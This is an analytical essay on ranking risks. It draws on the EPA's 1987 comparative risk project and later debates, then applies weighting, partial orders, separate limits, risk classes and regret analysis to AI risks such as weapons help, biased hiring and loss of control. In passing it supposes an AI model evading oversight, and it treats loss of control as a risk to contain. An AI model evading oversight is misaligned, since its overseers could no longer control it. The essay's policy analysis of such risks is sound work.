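In 1986 Lee Thomas, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), asked 75 of the agency's professionals to compare 31 environmental problems. According to *Comparative Risk*, an encyclopedia entry, they ranked the problems separately for four types of harm: cancer, other illnesses, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare effects" such as acid rain eating away at statues.

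The cancer volume of EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987) shows how much judgement went into the lists. Several members of the cancer group worried that an exact order would look more accurate than it was, so the group compromised by ranking the problems within five broad categories. Radon gas in homes tied for first place with workers' exposure to chemicals, although the group estimated that radon caused 5,000 to 20,000 lung cancers a year and had estimated only about 250 cases for the chemicals. The chemical estimate covered just four substances, and workers might be exposed to more than 20,000. The group placed ozone depletion in the second category, lower than the forecasts implied, because the forecasts were so uncertain.

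Global warming went into the lowest category because the group identified no cancer risk from it. Yet Resources' *Comparative Risk and the States* lists global warming among the problems rated as the biggest risks to the nation in the project as a whole. A single list would have required the EPA to decide how much weight to give cancers relative to climate change. The EPA avoided that decision by keeping the lists separate.

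The cancer group also warned readers not to treat its ranking as a list of priorities for regulation. It had not considered how far regulation could reduce each risk, what that would cost, or whether the EPA had the legal power to act.

The project's best-known finding was that the agency's spending didn't match the risks. According to a summary by GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, hazardous waste sites received a great deal of attention and money although officials rated their risk as relatively low, while indoor air pollution and pesticides received far less. Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, a campaign newsletter, noted that the report itself gave a reason for caution about moving money to match the ranking. The attention might be what kept the well-funded problems small.

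The ranking couldn't settle this because it measured residual risk, the risk that remains once existing controls are working (Konisky 2001, *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis*). An agency that cut inspections wherever residual risk was low could undo its own successes. A ranking of AI risks could mislead in the same way if developers' safeguards were the reason few people had used chatbots to make weapons.

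Konisky reports that *Unfinished Business* did not immediately shift the EPA's resources. This was partly because the EPA works under about a dozen statutes, each with its own standards, and GAO said that these statutes left it little freedom to set priorities by risk across its programs. The idea of ranking risks still spread. The EPA Science Advisory Board's *Reducing Risk* (1990) reviewed the project at the request of the agency's next head, and in 1992 the EPA issued a strategic plan that made reducing risk its overall goal. By 2001, all ten EPA regional offices and more than thirty states and municipalities had completed their own rankings.

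Most of those projects ranked risks to human health, ecosystems and quality of life separately. Many then tried to combine the three lists into one, which Konisky says proved difficult because the three are largely incommensurable. He still thinks rankings of health risks can be credible and useful. The experience of these projects supports ranking risks within one type of harm much more than ranking them across all types.

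### The argument over "worst things first"

In November 1992, supporters and critics of the EPA's approach met for three days in Annapolis, Maryland. Adam Finkel and Dominic Golding edited the papers, which Resources for the Future published as *Worst things first?* (1994). Some critics feared that collecting the data would delay action on obvious problems, or that experts would take over decisions that belonged to the public. Others asked how anyone could compare cancers with whales. The objection most relevant here was that ranking problems was an intellectual exercise when the country needed solutions. Mary O'Brien accordingly titled her paper "A Proposal to Address, Rather than Rank, Environmental Problems".

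The critics offered three alternatives. Barry Commoner wanted to prevent pollution, Robert Bullard wanted decisions to take account of who was exposed to it, and Nicholas Ashford wanted policy to promote innovation in industry. Each proposal drew a reply. John Graham, for instance, argued that the country needed both pollution prevention and comparisons of risk. Participants generally agreed that several ways of setting priorities were legitimate, but clashed over whether those ways could work together.

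Driesen's history of US law gives some support to the worry about delay. In its first two decades administering the Clean Air Act, the EPA regulated only seven hazardous air pollutants. In 1990 Congress lost patience and listed 189 itself. It also barred lawsuits over some of the EPA's schedules, because disputes over the order of tasks could delay the clean-up and no one benefits from an order alone. This evidence is indirect, since much of the delay came from studying chemicals one at a time and not from comparing unlike risks. Congress also often ordered tasks crudely, setting early deadlines for large sources of pollution and later ones, or none, for small sources.

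### Weights and partial orders

Anyone who keeps separate lists for different harms, as the EPA did, can still compare some risks without merging the lists. Suppose three AI risks have the following scores out of 5 for deaths and for violations of rights. For illustration, the scores are cardinal. Deaths have weight w, and rights have weight 1 − w.

| Risk | Deaths | Rights | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
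| A | 5 | 3 | 5w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 2w |
| B | 4 | 3 | 4w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + w |
| C | 2 | 5 | 2w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − 3w |

A ranks above B at any weight, provided that deaths count for something, because A is worse on deaths and no better on rights. C's position depends on the weight:

A ranks above C if 3 + 2w > 5 − 3w, so w > 0.4

B ranks above C if 3 + w > 5 − 3w, so w > 0.5

The order is therefore C, A, B when the weight on deaths is below 0.4; A, C, B when it is between 0.4 and 0.5; and A, B, C when it is above 0.5.

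A committee can use these thresholds to check whether its disagreement about weights affects the ranking. If its members' weights on deaths range from 0.55 to 0.9, they all accept the same order and can stop arguing about the exact figure. If the weights range from 0.2 to 0.8, they agree only that A ranks above B, so B is never first. Someone who considers deaths and rights incommensurable will reject every weight but can still rank A above B.

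The thresholds are less secure than the comparison of A with B. Suppose the top score for rights stood for something much worse than the step from 4 to 5 suggests, and C's 5 became an 8. A would then rank above C only if the weight on deaths were more than 0.625. Stretching the scale in this way could not put B above A.

Few comparisons are as easy as the one between A and B when there are many types of harm. If two risks had unrelated scores in ten areas, as many as in the MIT panel's severity table, the chance that one was worse in all ten would be 2 × (½)¹⁰, or about 0.2%. Among the 276 possible pairs of 24 risks, we would expect fewer than one such pair. There would be more in practice, because real scores are related. A disaster that kills many people, for example, usually also costs a lot of money. But without weights, most of the list would probably still be unordered.

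### A separate limit for each risk

Another method is to set a limit for each kind of risk and require developers to stay within all of them. The European Union (EU) has adopted a version of this for the most advanced general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes a chapter on safety and security that gives companies one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet their duties under the Act.

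The European Commission, quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says the Act obliges these companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to fundamental rights, help with chemical or biological weapons, and loss of control. Under the Code's fourth commitment, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies specify criteria for accepting such risks and then decide whether to go on developing, selling or using the model. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that companies must set measurable tiers of model capability in advance, and should release the model only when every systemic risk is acceptable.

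With separate limits, safety in one respect can't make up for danger in another. Suppose a model shows no sign of evading oversight but gives novices expert help with pathogens. A weighted score might let the first result offset the second. Under the Code, the company should hold the model back until it has dealt with the pathogen risk, and nobody has to compare that risk with loss of control.

A large weakness of the method is that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. One developer could set a limit ten times as high as another's and still follow the Code. However, companies must set the tiers beforehand, so they can't easily relax them when a profitable model is ready for release.

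Separate limits can also let risks add up. If ten independent dangers each had a 0.9% chance of causing a disaster and the limit for each was 1%, all ten would pass, but the chance of at least one disaster would be about 8.6%. And once every danger is within its limit, the limits give no guidance on where to spend additional money.

The better-known tiers of the AI Act instead sort uses of AI. The Act bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, which include screening job applicants, though those duties had not taken effect as of October 2026. It requires chatbots and some other systems to disclose that they are AI, and it adds few rules for most remaining uses. These tiers form a coarse ordinal scale across unlike harms. Legislators agreed on it without a common unit for measuring those harms, and it doesn't rank uses within a tier.

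The hiring tool comes under these tiers, while help with a weapon and loss of control come mainly under the rules for general-purpose models. When the Code appeared, the systemic-risk part of those rules applied to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The EU can therefore regulate all three risks without deciding which is biggest.

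### Matching the strategy to the kind of risk

Some risks call for different kinds of response, regardless of their size. In *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management*, Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn (2002) sort risks into six classes named after figures in Greek myth. Besides probability and severity, they consider how uncertain both are, how long the damage lasts, whether people can reverse it, and how strongly the public reacts.

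| Class | Typical risk | Example | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | Very unlikely but disastrous | A dam failure | Risk-based |
| Cyclops | Severity fairly clear, probability uncertain | An earthquake | Risk-based |
| Pythia | Probability and severity both uncertain | Sudden climate change | Precautionary |
| Pandora's box | Widespread, lasting and hard to reverse | Persistent pollutants | Precautionary |
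| Cassandra | Likely and severe, but long delayed | Gradual climate change | Discursive |
| Medusa | Small in experts' eyes but widely feared | Electromagnetic fields | Discursive |

In a risk-based strategy, experts estimate the danger and governments reduce its probability or its potential for disaster. A precautionary strategy is for risks that experts can't estimate well, and relies on containing them, watching for early signs and looking for safer substitutes. A discursive strategy tries to build awareness, trust and agreement when the main obstacle is that people ignore the danger or distrust those who assess it.

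Klinke and Renn's classes can be applied to the three AI cases, though they did not write about them. Help with a weapon resembles Cyclops, since people know roughly what a pandemic can do but not how likely an AI-assisted one is. Loss of control probably belongs with Pythia, which would mean containing tests and limiting what AI agents can reach. Biased hiring might be a Cassandra if it slowly shut a group out of work across a whole labour market. A government could pursue the strategies for all three classes at once without comparing the sizes of the risks.

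But the old disagreement returns when people have to choose a class for a risk. Someone who thinks extinction by AI is a fantasy will treat loss of control as a Medusa and want to calm the public, which someone who puts the probability of extinction at 20% will find reckless. Klinke and Renn's scheme is most useful for people who agree on what they know about a risk but disagree about what to do. It also doesn't determine how much money each strategy should get.

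### Measures that hold up under many forecasts

Forecasts about AI differ widely, so a government can look for measures that would work acceptably well whichever forecast is right. Decision analysts call such measures robust. The invented scores below show how much better or worse three policies would be than making no new rules, depending on how dangerous AI turns out to be.

| Policy | Low danger | Medium danger | High danger |
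|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Isolate risky tests and report breaches | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| Ban larger models for ten years | −40 | −20 | 40 |

In every column, isolating tests and reporting breaches is better than doing nothing, so people can support it without agreeing on the probability of each column or even on exact scores. This is particularly useful when the gap between Belief and Plausibility is wide, because more argument about the probability is then unlikely to settle much.

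But the ban would do far more good if the danger were high. One way to choose is to compare regret, meaning how far a policy falls short of the best one in each column. The worst regret is 40 for no new rules, 25 for isolating tests (both in the last column), and 41 for the ban (in the first). A government that wanted to minimize its worst regret would isolate tests.

Suppose the ban scored 100 under high danger because it prevented extinction. The worst regret from isolating tests would rise to 85, while the ban's would stay at 41, so an analyst using the same rule would choose the ban. People who put existential risk first can raise that score as high as they like by counting future lives. Minimising regret therefore requires a common unit of value, and the result depends on which forecasts the analyst chooses to include. Looking only for measures that beat doing nothing partly avoids both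 problems, but it may favour measures that are too cautious.

### Hidden rates of exchange

People who favour comparing risks have a good reply to all four methods, which is that limits and budgets still imply rates of exchange between harms, and leaving the rates unstated only hides them. Suppose that meeting a limit on pathogens costs $50 million for each death prevented, and meeting a limit on faulty medical software costs $5 million. Moving $50 million from the first to the second would let one more person die and save ten others. The limits therefore give a death from a pathogen ten times the weight of a death from faulty software, though nobody chose that ratio.

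Stephen Breyer, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, made a similar case against environmental rules, judging them by their cost per life saved. Driesen objects that this ignores illness and damage to ecosystems, and that high costs are evidence of inefficient spending, not of badly ordered priorities. The first objection matters a great deal when a measure protects rights or privacy. But when two rules prevent deaths and little else, Breyer's comparison is hard to dismiss, and a government that refuses to make it could let people die needlessly.

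The exchange rate implied by spending is much weaker evidence of what anyone believes when it compares deaths with rights. A legislature might divide a fund between pandemic defence and protection from surveillance after public hearings. It could publish its reasons, hear objections from groups that lost out, and vote again the following year. An economist could divide one share by the number of deaths prevented and the other by the number of people protected, and call the result the price of a right, but the legislators need not accept that figure or feel bound by it next time. People can accept a procedure as fair even if it measures nothing, as two children might when their parents toss a coin to decide who gets a spare ticket.

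A fair procedure can still produce a bad decision, and being able to revise that decision doesn't help after an unrecoverable disaster. The procedure would also work better if people could see the rates at which its decisions implicitly trade one harm against another. Legislators might well change their minds if they learned that they were paying ten times as much to prevent one death as another. Publishing these rates alongside the reasons for a decision would answer much of the complaint that they are hidden, without making anyone treat them as the true value of a right.

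Formal rankings can help or harm that kind of discussion. In slides for a talk, Fischhoff (2013), who studies how people judge risks, lists helping public deliberation as a possible result of setting priorities systematically. He also lists suppressing deliberation among the dangers, along with spreading resources thin and losing touch with planning.

### When one budget has to cover everything

Avoiding a ranking is hardest when a single fixed budget has to cover every AI risk. A regulator with one inspector left to assign has to choose between auditing hiring software and checking a developer's safeguards against bioterrorism. Creating separate funds for present harms and catastrophes would only pass the decision to whoever sets the size of each fund.

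A regulator doesn't need a complete ranking to set priorities. If she can pay for ten of twelve projects, she has to decide which two to drop, but she doesn't have to rank the other ten. She can begin by dropping any project that costs at least as much as another and reduces none of the risks by more. If that removes only one, she will have to choose between projects that protect people from different harms. Her choice ranks those projects for this budget only, and a new measure or a change in costs could reverse it next year even if the risks stay the same.

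How much effort to put into a formal ranking depends on the circumstances. Fischhoff suggests that the efficiency of ranking may depend on how disordered the existing priorities are, how much it costs to learn more and how precise the answer has to be. A ministry that has never compared its spending on AI with any estimate of risk might gain a lot from sorting its projects into three rough groups. If it then had to choose between the last two projects in the middle group, it would probably learn more by asking what each would achieve than by asking experts to rate the risks again.
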